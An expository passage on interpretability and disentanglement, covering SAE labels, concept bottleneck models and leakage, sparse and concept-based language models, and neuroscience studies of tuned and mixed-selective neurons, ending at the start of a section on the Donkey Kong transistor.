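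Researchers who want to trace a circuit often use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and do not claim that their numerical results apply to them. It would be worth comparing transcoders with partly random versions in the same way.

### What a readable label establishes

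Suppose absorption stops an SAE's animal latent from activating on texts about dogs, and a language model labels the latent "animals". In the interpretability test, 50 of the 100 texts activate the latent. They mention cats or horses, so the label predicts them correctly. The other 50 are random texts that do not activate it. If two of them are about dogs, the label's predictions are wrong for those two, but it still scores 0.98.

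If a latent's short, readable label scores well, the label predicts the latent's activity on texts like those in the test. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, this is only a correlation, and showing that the model uses the latent requires an intervention. Even if an intervention shows this, another SAE may describe the same effect with different latents.

How much this matters depends on how people use the label. If a latent labelled "deception" becomes active, a developer has a reason to look more closely, and a false alarm wastes some of her time. She learns much less if the latent stays at zero, because a more specific latent may have absorbed the case, or the wording may have left the latent just below the cutoff.

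## Do networks built around separate concepts show how they reach an answer?

Researchers use SAEs to look for separate parts in a model that wasn't designed to have them. Developers can also build the separation in from the start, for example by giving some of a network's variables fixed meanings and making its answer depend on them.

### A bird classifier with named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a classifier of this kind for 200 species of birds. They used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs with notes on 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bird has red wings. The classifier works in two steps:

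1. An image network turns the photograph into 112 scores, one for each concept.
2. A linear model turns these scores into a score for each species, and the species with the highest score wins.

The second step receives only the concept scores, so they form a bottleneck between image and answer. A user can also correct the scores and run the second step again, for example if the network has mistaken a red wing for a black one.

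Koh and colleagues trained the two steps in three ways. In the *independent* version, the second step learns from the true concepts. In the *sequential* version, it learns from the scores that the finished first step produces. The *joint* version trains both steps together to minimise

error on the species + λ × error on the concepts

so it can adjust the concept scores to make them more useful for recognising species.

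| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (read out with probes) |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in the joint model and by more than six in the other two. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, it did not lower accuracy. When the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test, the bottleneck models got 48–50% of the birds wrong, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as red wings, so the bottleneck models had seen it against many backgrounds during training.

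To simulate users correcting a model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, though only after several corrections. These results are optimistic because the simulated users never made a mistake. But when the researchers gave very little weight to the concepts in a joint X-ray model, correcting them made the model slightly worse.

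A bottleneck makes only the second step, from concepts to answer, readable. The linear model shows how much "red wings" counted towards "cardinal", but the image network that decided the wings were red is as hard to understand as any other image network.

### Turning the axes towards concepts

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, wanted to see how a network builds up a concept layer by layer. Their module first *whitens* a layer's activations, shifting and rescaling them so that every axis has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. Whitened activations stay whitened after any rotation. This freedom to rotate made it impossible to tell size and brightness from their mixtures without labels, but here the researchers can use labelled examples of each concept to choose the rotation.

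Suppose that, after whitening, pictures of aeroplanes average (0.6, 0.8) and pictures of beds average (−0.8, 0.6). The module picks perpendicular axes that give each concept the highest possible average on its own axis. The first axis points along (0.6, 0.8), so aeroplanes average 1 on it and beds average 0. These pictures can come from a separate dataset, so the main one doesn't need concept labels.

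Chen and colleagues report that adding the module to a trained network takes one more pass through the training data and leaves accuracy about the same. In early layers, the pictures that scored highest on the aeroplane axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and those that scored highest on the bed axis had warm colours. This helps show what information the network has at that stage. But the method does not force the network to base its answer on the labelled concepts, and its inventors say that it does not fully explain the computation. It also makes the axes uncorrelated, so they cannot exactly match concepts that usually appear together, such as beds and pillows.

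*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and others, includes two kinds of disentanglement among its ten "grand challenges" for the field. The first is to disentangle a network completely using labelled concepts, and the second is to do so at least partly without labels. Concept whitening illustrates why the first challenge was still open. A layer may have hundreds of axes, and concept whitening gives a meaning only to those for which somebody has collected examples. Without labelled examples, researchers would also need another way to choose how to rotate the axes.

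### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck can also fail in a less visible way. Suppose a classifier has to recognise equal numbers of cardinals, summer tanagers and crows from one concept, "red wings". Both cardinals and summer tanagers have them in this example, so a classifier that knew only the true answer could get at most two thirds of the birds right. But the first step produces a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

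| Bird | Red wings? | Score | Species predicted from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | yes | 0.95 | cardinal |
| Summer tanager | yes | 0.85 | summer tanager |
| Crow | no | 0.05 | crow |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. Species accuracy is also perfect, because the second step has learned to map 0.95 to "cardinal" and 0.85 to "summer tanager". The explanation "it is a tanager because it has red wings" leaves out the difference in scores that separated the tanager from the cardinal.

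Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts, here 100% − 67%, or 33 percentage points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) measures information instead. The true concept provides 0.92 bits about the species and the score provides 1.58, so 0.67 bits have leaked. The paper calls this task leakage, and uses "inter-concept leakage" when one concept's score carries extra information about another.

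Because of leakage, an accurate correction can make the model's answer wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that the tanager's wings are red and raises the score from 0.85 to 1, the model will change its answer to "cardinal".

In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and others traced leakage both to scores that encode extra information and to label predictors that exploit irrelevant concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Andrei Margeloiu and others used post-hoc methods to test whether concept scores depended on the matching features of the image, such as the wings for a wing-colour score, and found no such correspondence. Post-hoc methods can mislead, which weakens this evidence, but it fits the other findings.

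*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) provides a more direct test. Classifiers trained on the true concepts for each photograph recognised only about 37% of the birds, while published concept models typically exceed 70%. To explain the gap, the paper considers whether the models bypass the concept scores or whether the scores contain hidden information, as in the example with red wings.

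The notes on individual photographs are noisy, which lowers the 37% and may also explain some of the gap. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having them. All birds of a species then share the same 112 answers, which can work almost like a code for the species. A network could learn to recognise the crow first and fill in "black wings" afterwards, even if the photograph does not show the wings. Its scores would match the labels, but the explanation would wrongly present the black wings as a reason for recognising the crow.

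### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second step. In the example, this removes the leak and lowers the accuracy to 67%. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that such "hard" concepts leak more than soft (unrounded) ones. Rounding alone cannot increase leakage, because it never adds information to a score. But a network trained with hard concepts could still leak information by answering an irrelevant question wrongly, for example by marking every tanager as having a long beak.

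Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, to recover lost accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this may make them less interpretable than the original design, since a longer list has more room for leaked information. Information can leak because ordinary training requires a score to contain its concept but does not keep other information out.

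*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds such a requirement. It penalises the information the concepts carry about the image, while preserving what they carry about the label. In tests with six kinds of concept model on three image datasets, the method raised accuracy on the labels, greatly reduced leakage and predicted the concepts at least as well as before. The results are encouraging, but it is not clear that the penalty prevents task leakage. In the example with red wings, the extra 0.67 bits are entirely about the species, which is the kind of information the method is designed to keep.

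*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence which other concepts and labels, and also reports less leakage. None of these remedies can supply a concept that is missing from the list. If the concepts do not distinguish cardinals from tanagers, a developer has to accept lower accuracy, let the scores leak, or pass the remaining information through a separate channel. Koh and colleagues pointed out that with such a side channel, a user who corrects "red wings" cannot be sure that the channel isn't also passing on information about the wings. But people can at least measure how much a separate channel contributes.

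### Making a language model's units compete

Language models pose a harder problem, because nobody has a list of 112 concepts that covers most of what people write. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make units more readable without choosing their meanings. They replaced the function that each layer applies to its units with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. A unit that is active alone keeps nearly all of its value, while units that are active together weaken one another. Training should therefore favour features that have a unit to themselves.

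Three of the researchers judged 60 units from each model without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

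SoLU alone made the models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step called LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's values to a standard spread, removed almost all of this loss. But it probably did so by letting the network mix features again. Here is what happens to a feature with its own unit and to a weaker feature spread over two units:

| | Before | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
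| One unit | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| Two units | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The researchers inspected the values after SoLU, where the spread-out feature looks about ten times weaker than the other. The rest of the network receives the values after LayerNorm, where the two features are similarly strong. Someone who looked only at the readable units could easily miss the spread-out feature and believe they understood the layer.

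To check this, one researcher sorted about a thousand text examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text, but the sorting was informal and he knew which examples were which. The team later lost confidence in its main test as well, because a unit may have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

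It is also less clear now that ordinary units need such help. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the units of ordinary language models provide as sparse a description as SAE latents do, and use them to trace circuits. A sparse description is easier to study because it has few parts, although each part may still be hard to interpret.

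### Removing most of the connections

Readable units are of limited use if each one connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

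They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well, fixing every part outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

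The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. First, one unit becomes active at either kind of opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

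Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits and left the rest of each network intact. This severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the rest of the network did not contain a complete backup. That possibility remained open for the many XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

Their best evidence is that their explanation of one circuit correctly predicted new mistakes, which is much more convincing than fitting known examples. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but two in a hundred give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did.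 Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also caused errors, as they expected. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same problem with long lists.

The three circuits the researchers worked out by hand were among the simplest, and each took about a day. More complicated tasks still involved units with several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since examined single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

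Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the quotation-mark variable in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This method might let researchers study one behaviour of a large model at a time, but so far Gao and colleagues have tried it on only two simple tasks and a four-layer model.

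### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs applied the concept bottleneck to a much larger language model, with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) says the model can trace each piece of text it generates to concepts that people understand. The company's post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

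The technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes something less strict. The company used automatic labelling to build a library of over 33,000 concepts and to mark where they occur in the training text. Just before the model chooses its words, a module splits the activations into three parts:

activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

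The known concepts come from the library. The model learns far more unknown concepts, which represent what the library misses, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score for each possible word is also an exact sum of three contributions. A developer can see how much "Risk and Danger" added to an answer about investing, and strengthen or weaken that concept.

The sum would be exact even if the known concepts contributed almost nothing, since the residual always makes up the difference. Guide Labs therefore measures the share of the score that comes from concepts, and reports 0.876 for Steerling. But this figure counts known and unknown concepts together. Two invented predictions show why that matters:

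| Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Residual | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.876 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.876 |

Only the first depends mainly on named concepts. Guide Labs says in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) that it has since identified thousands of the unknown concepts, including one for British spelling. It had to interpret these after training, so they need the same checks as SAE latents.

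Guide Labs also tested whether the names of the known concepts make sense. People saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them, from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and deliberately wrong but similar names 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the library is readable, but the words came from the labelled text, not from the model. For the model's own concepts, the company had a language model rate how well each name fitted the words that the concept makes more likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

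Steerling can leak information too. Its report gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The variable's calculated effect would be correct, but its name would describe only part of what it encodes. To discourage this, the developers replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during part of the training.

In the company's own tests, Steerling comes within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison does not isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models differ in many other ways. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that it reduces performance slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. But Steerling used 760 times as much computing power as the largest of those models without the module, so applying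 this conclusion to a model of Steerling's size is an extrapolation.

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the rest belong to a transformer that determines which concepts should be active, and the three-part sum does not show how the transformer does this.

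## Does the brain keep factors separate?

Developers have to train an artificial network to keep variables separate or build the separation in. Brains may have developed separate variables without a designer, since neuroscientists have found many neurons that seem to respond to one thing, such as an edge, a face or a film star. But they have also found many that respond to mixtures of things.

### Reading one neuron at a time

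A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. An experimenter can place an electrode beside a neuron, show the animal a series of stimuli and measure the neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Plotting this rate against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line, gives a tuning curve. The stimulus at the curve's peak is the neuron's preferred stimulus.

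Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Many fired strongly in response to an edge at one angle and hardly at all to a perpendicular one. Other researchers later found neurons further along the visual pathway, in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), that responded much more to faces than to other objects.

The most famous examples come from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and others described neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that seemed to respond to a single person or place. One fired in response to very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *Simple and complex cells revisited* adds that some of these "concept cells" also respond to a written name. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual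 representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), cells that had responded to a noun became active again when the reader reached a pronoun that referred to it.

Naming a neuron's preference may not explain the neuron, because experimenters can find only the preferences they test. Hubel and Wiesel were showing a cat dots on glass slides when a neuron fired at the faint shadow of a slide's edge, so they discovered the preference for edges partly by luck.

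Suppose a person knows 10,000 people and things, and one of their neurons responds to 50 of them. An experimenter who shows the person a random 100 of the 10,000 has about a 39% chance of seeing any response. If the neuron responds, it has a 77% chance of responding to exactly one of the 100. The experimenter would then name the neuron after that person or thing and miss the other 49. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a concept cell could be polysemantic without anyone noticing.

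A neuron's preferred stimulus may also be only half of its description. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a 2026 paper on the visual area V4, each neuron that is not highly selective responds in a graded way along an axis from the images that activate it most to those that activate it least.

### An axis for every face cell

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, tested a more exact description of face cells. They described each face with 50 numbers (Simons Foundation, *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code*, 2017). Some gave the face's shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others gave its appearance with shape removed. The researchers recorded 205 cells while two macaques looked at 2,000 faces. Of these cells, 106 were in one face-selective patch and 99 in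 another (Scientific American, *How We Save Face*).

A simple formula described the cells well. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes it as

r = c · f + c₀

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers for the face, c is a list of weights that belongs to the cell, and c₀ is a constant. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, and changes to the face that are perpendicular to this axis have no effect. Suppose a cell has a weight of 0.6 for nose width, 0.8 for eye size and zero for everything else, and that average features count as 0. A nose width of 1 with average eyes adds 0.6 to its response. So does a nose width of −1 with an eye size of 1.5. The cell alone can't distinguish the two faces, but a population of cells with different axes can, and Chang and Tsao were able to reconstruct the faces precisely from the cells' activity.

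The formula gives every cell its own axis, which can combine several features, as in the example. The axis code is therefore evidence that face cells follow a simple rule, but not that each cell represents a factor people could name. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reported instead that each cell was tuned to one of the 50 axes, which would be close to a disentangled code.

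In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that the study had "cracked the code". They pointed out that researchers had long explained face recognition by the joint activity of many neurons. They considered the supposed alternative, a "grandmother cell" that fires for only one person, a straw man. Their objection is that the idea was not new, which does not refute the formula.

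More recent recordings qualify the formula. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports no correlation between the axes of face cells measured with faces and those measured with other objects. When shown a face, a cell first used the same axis as for objects, then switched to its face axis about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. A label such as "nose width" may therefore be correct for a cell only with certain images and at certain moments.

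### Matching latents to neurons

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) examines whether individual face cells correspond to the latents of a β-VAE, the model that tends to separate factors by penalizing the information in its latents. The researchers reused recordings of 159 cells in one face patch, AM, from two macaques shown 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on mirror images of nearly the same photographs.

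The model shown in detail had 11 informative latents, for properties such as age, hairstyle and smiling. Three hundred people each chose a label for every latent from 17 options. On average, 32% agreed on the most popular label, compared with about 12% by chance. Some latents were much easier to name than others, with agreement ranging from 11% to 71%.

To compare latents with neurons, the researchers predicted each cell's firing rate from all the latents and scored how concentrated the weights were, much as DCI does. They also computed this *alignment* score for several other models:

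- the active appearance model, a largely handcrafted description of faces
- VGG, a deep network trained with labels
- a plain autoencoder and an ordinary VAE
- two classical methods for finding variables in data, principal component analysis and ICA
- a classifier with the same encoder as the β-VAE.

The β-VAEs had significantly higher alignment than all of these. They also matched randomly chosen groups of the monkeys' cells, which the researchers used as a ceiling. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement that needs no labels.

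To address the problem of rotated codes, Higgins and colleagues also replaced the real cells with artificial ones, each a random weighted mixture of the originals. The β-VAE's alignment fell sharply, so its latents corresponded to individual cells and not merely to directions in the whole population's activity.

The match was also close enough to reconstruct faces from the cells' activity. For 62 faces held out of training, the researchers estimated each of 12 latents from a different cell and passed the estimates to the decoder, which produced recognisable images of the faces. The plain autoencoder needed 30 cells and the VAE needed 27.

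This is the best evidence for disentangled neurons, but it covers only some of the cells. For about 10% of the cells, a single latent explained more than half as much of the variation in firing as all 50 variables of the active appearance model together. The β-VAE as a whole explained less of the population's activity than that model. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to the small set of photographs, and report that a β-VAE trained on a more suitable set found at least twice as many factors. The photographs were also frontal and normally lit, so the experiment could not test whether the cells separate identity from pose or lighting, which is much of the difficulty in recognising a face.

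Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, took a similar approach with people in brain scanners. Raters could interpret most of the model's latents, and the latents predicted the fMRI signals well. But fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons. It would give much the same signal whether each neuron represented one factor or several. The study therefore supports disentangled latents as a way to describe brain activity, but provides little evidence about whether single neurons keep factors separate.

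### When separate neurons are cheaper

Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled images alone do not favour a code that separates factors over a rotated one that mixes them. If the brain does separate factors without labels, something else must favour the separate code. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), James Whittington and others propose two constraints: firing rates can't be negative, and both spikes and connections use energy.

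Suppose two independent factors, x and y, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two neurons could represent them separately with the rates

1 + x and 1 + y

The 1 is a baseline, as low as it can be without allowing a negative rate. If the energy cost is the average squared rate, each neuron costs 1 + 1/3, and the pair costs 2.67. Two other neurons could carry the same information in rotated form:

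1.41 + (x + y)/√2 and 1.41 + (x − y)/√2

These neurons need a higher baseline because x and y can both be −1 at once, which makes the first sum −1.41. The pair's energy use is now 4.67. If rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline and both would use 0.67. Saving energy therefore favours separate neurons only when rates cannot be negative.

The argument also requires connections to use energy, since otherwise neurons could fire very faintly and strong connections could amplify the result. The rest of the brain must be able to recover the factors from weighted sums, and the factors must vary independently. Suppose instead that x and y are never both extreme: their absolute values never add up to more than 1, and all combinations within that limit are equally likely. The mixed neurons then need a baseline of only 0.71 and use 1.33 units of energy, compared with 2.33 for the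 separate ones. So the theory predicts mixed neurons for factors that limit each other in this way.

The theory gives a plausible reason for the cells that Higgins and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that the need to save energy produced them. It also concerns a network that has to represent x and y, not one that has to combine them.

### Why a simple readout benefits from mixing

Suppose an animal must press left for picture A and right for picture B in context 1, and the reverse in context 2. The context changes from time to time without warning. One neuron, s, fires at 1 for picture A and 0 for picture B. Another, k, fires at 0 in context 1 and 1 in context 2. The animal should press left if exactly one of the two neurons fires at 1, and right otherwise.

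A third neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold can't work this out from s and k. It has to stay silent when both are 0, so its threshold can't be negative. It has to fire when only s is active and when only k is active, so both weights must exceed the threshold. But then it also fires when both are active, and the answer should be "right". The problem disappears with one more input, a neuron that fires only for A in context 2. Its rate is s × k, and the readout can compute

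s + k − 2sk

which is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right".

Neuroscientists call a neuron like this *nonlinear mixed selective* because its response is not a weighted sum of separate responses to picture and context. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Mattia Rigotti and others coined the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

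In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 such neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others they had to recall it. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions. One neuron responded when object C came first, but more strongly in blocks with the recognition test. The researchers could still tell the kind of test from the population's activity after they added noise that removed every neuron's average preference for one kind.

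They then estimated how many ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two groups a simple readout could learn. With enough neurons, it could learn nearly all of the 2^24 (about 17 million) possible ways. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable, it could learn fewer than 2^8, or 256. The number also fell when the monkeys made recall errors. The estimate of 17 million relies partly on artificial neurons made by relabelling the recorded ones, and no monkey needs to learn that many sortings. But the comparison shows that if a brain had only neurons that are easy to name, a simple readout could learn far fewer sortings from them.

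Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found more neurons that mix factors nonlinearly in prefrontal than in parietal cortex. Mixing may also have benefits beyond flexibility. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes help the brain transmit information reliably, even when no task requires combining the factors.

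### Separate directions, mixed neurons

The choice between separate and mixed neurons leaves out another possibility, that a population keeps variables apart although none of its neurons do. Here are the firing rates of two invented neurons, M and N, in the task with pictures and contexts:

| Picture | Context | M | N | 4M + 3N | 3M − 4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 17 | 9 | 95 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 17 | 95 | −35 |
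| A | 2 | 9 | 3 | 45 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 11 | 45 | −35 |

Neurons M and N each respond to both the picture and the context, but 4M + 3N depends only on the context, and 3M − 4N depends only on the picture. An experimenter who recorded only M might call it a detector for "A in context 1".

If we plot M against N, the four conditions are the corners of a square. Going from context 2 to context 1 always adds 8 to M and 6 to N, and going from picture B to picture A always adds 6 to M and subtracts 8 from N. These two directions are perpendicular, so the code keeps the factors separate geometrically, even though each neuron mixes them. If we measure rates from their average, the code fits the symmetry definition of disentanglement, which lets the separate parts be directions. It fails the definition that allows only one latent per factor, and its MIG is 0, because either neuron alone identifies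 both picture and context.

A readout trained to recognise the context from picture A alone would also work for picture B. But no readout could compute the correct button, because the two "left" conditions are at opposite corners of the square and no straight line separates them from the other two. A third neuron, P, could separate them by firing at 12 in the "left" conditions and at 8 in the others. The change from context 2 to context 1 is then (8, 6, 4) for picture A and (8, 6, −4) for picture B. These directions are no longer parallel, but they are similar enough that a readout trained on A still works for B. If P fired at 15 and 5 instead, the directions would be perpendicular, and the same readout would do no better than chance on B. A moderate amount of nonlinear mixing can therefore add flexibility without destroying generalisation.

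In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) looked for such codes in two monkeys. The task had four pictures and two hidden contexts, and switching contexts changed the correct action and the reward for every picture. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. They called a variable *abstract* if a linear readout trained on some conditions could identify it in conditions not used for training.

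The eight combinations of picture and context can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways, and the researchers tested all of them. This partly answers the worry that experimenters test only what they think of, although the researchers still chose the eight conditions. Just before a new picture appeared, a readout could learn nearly all 35 divisions of the previous trial's conditions. Very few divisions were abstract, but context and reward were among the abstract ones in all three areas. Neurons that responded to a single variable were rare, and the abstract codes did not depend especially on them. The readout could learn more divisions than a perfect square or box would allow, so the geometry resembled the example with P firing at 12 and 8.

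The monkeys' mistakes were related to how the brain areas encoded context. Before a mistake, a readout of context trained on some conditions generalised less well to the others in all three areas. But a readout trained on every condition identified context about as well as it did before a correct response, as far as the data could show.

Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. In its last hidden layer, only these two properties were abstract, although a readout could learn all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups. Training a network to report two variables can thus give them separate directions, without any pressure to give each variable its own unit.

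Human neurons show a similar pattern. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) and *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describe the same recordings from 17 patients with epilepsy. The analysis covered 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus. Patients had to press the correct button for each of four pictures, and every change of context reversed the correct button for all four. A patient who understood this could infer from one mistake that the context had changed, and then answer correctly for the other three pictures.

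In sessions where patients made this inference, the hippocampus represented both the context and the grouping of the pictures in an abstract format. In the other sessions, it represented neither abstractly. Some patients began to make the inference only after the researchers explained the rule, and their hippocampal codes acquired a similar geometry. When Courellis excluded the neurons that were individually tuned to context from the analysis, the remaining neurons still represented context abstractly.

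The researchers combined neurons from different patients and sessions into artificial populations, so the populations with and without inference mostly consisted of different neurons, which weakens the comparison. The link to behaviour is also a correlation, so the abstract code could result from understanding the task rather than cause it.

Mixed neurons with an orderly geometry also appear outside button-pressing tasks. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded hippocampal neurons while people chased virtual prey with a joystick. Single neurons responded to mixtures of the player's own position, the positions of prey and predator, and the direction of gaze. The researchers argue that the geometry of the population keeps these variables separate while still allowing generalisation. Mixed neurons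 and neurons that track a single factor can also occur in the same region. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that some neurons in mice fired on only one of four trial types, while others fired similarly on both trial types from the same hidden context.

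## Would the methods of neuroscience explain a system we already understand?

A neuroscientist who finds a tuned neuron or an orderly geometry usually has no correct answer to check the finding against. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore tests the field's standard methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor while the chip started three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons, each change from off to on as a spike, and the games as behaviours.

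### What the methods found

Engineers explain the chip as repeating a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. To add two numbers, for example, the arithmetic unit takes them from registers, which are small stores for numbers, and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. At every level, engineers know how the outputs depend on the inputs.

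Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods would lead towards this account. Here is what they got:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the examples shown has a direct role in brightness |
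| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs seem almost independent, but the group does not | The interactions are very simple |
| Average activity of a region | Rhythms that resemble those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
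| Dimensionality reduction, which describes all the transistors with a few shared patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about what the chip computes |

Dimensionality reduction was the most successful method, because it found variables that the chip uses. But Jonas and Kording recognised these variables by comparing the patterns it found with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and a neuroscientist has no such list. They also chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

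### The Donkey Kong transistor

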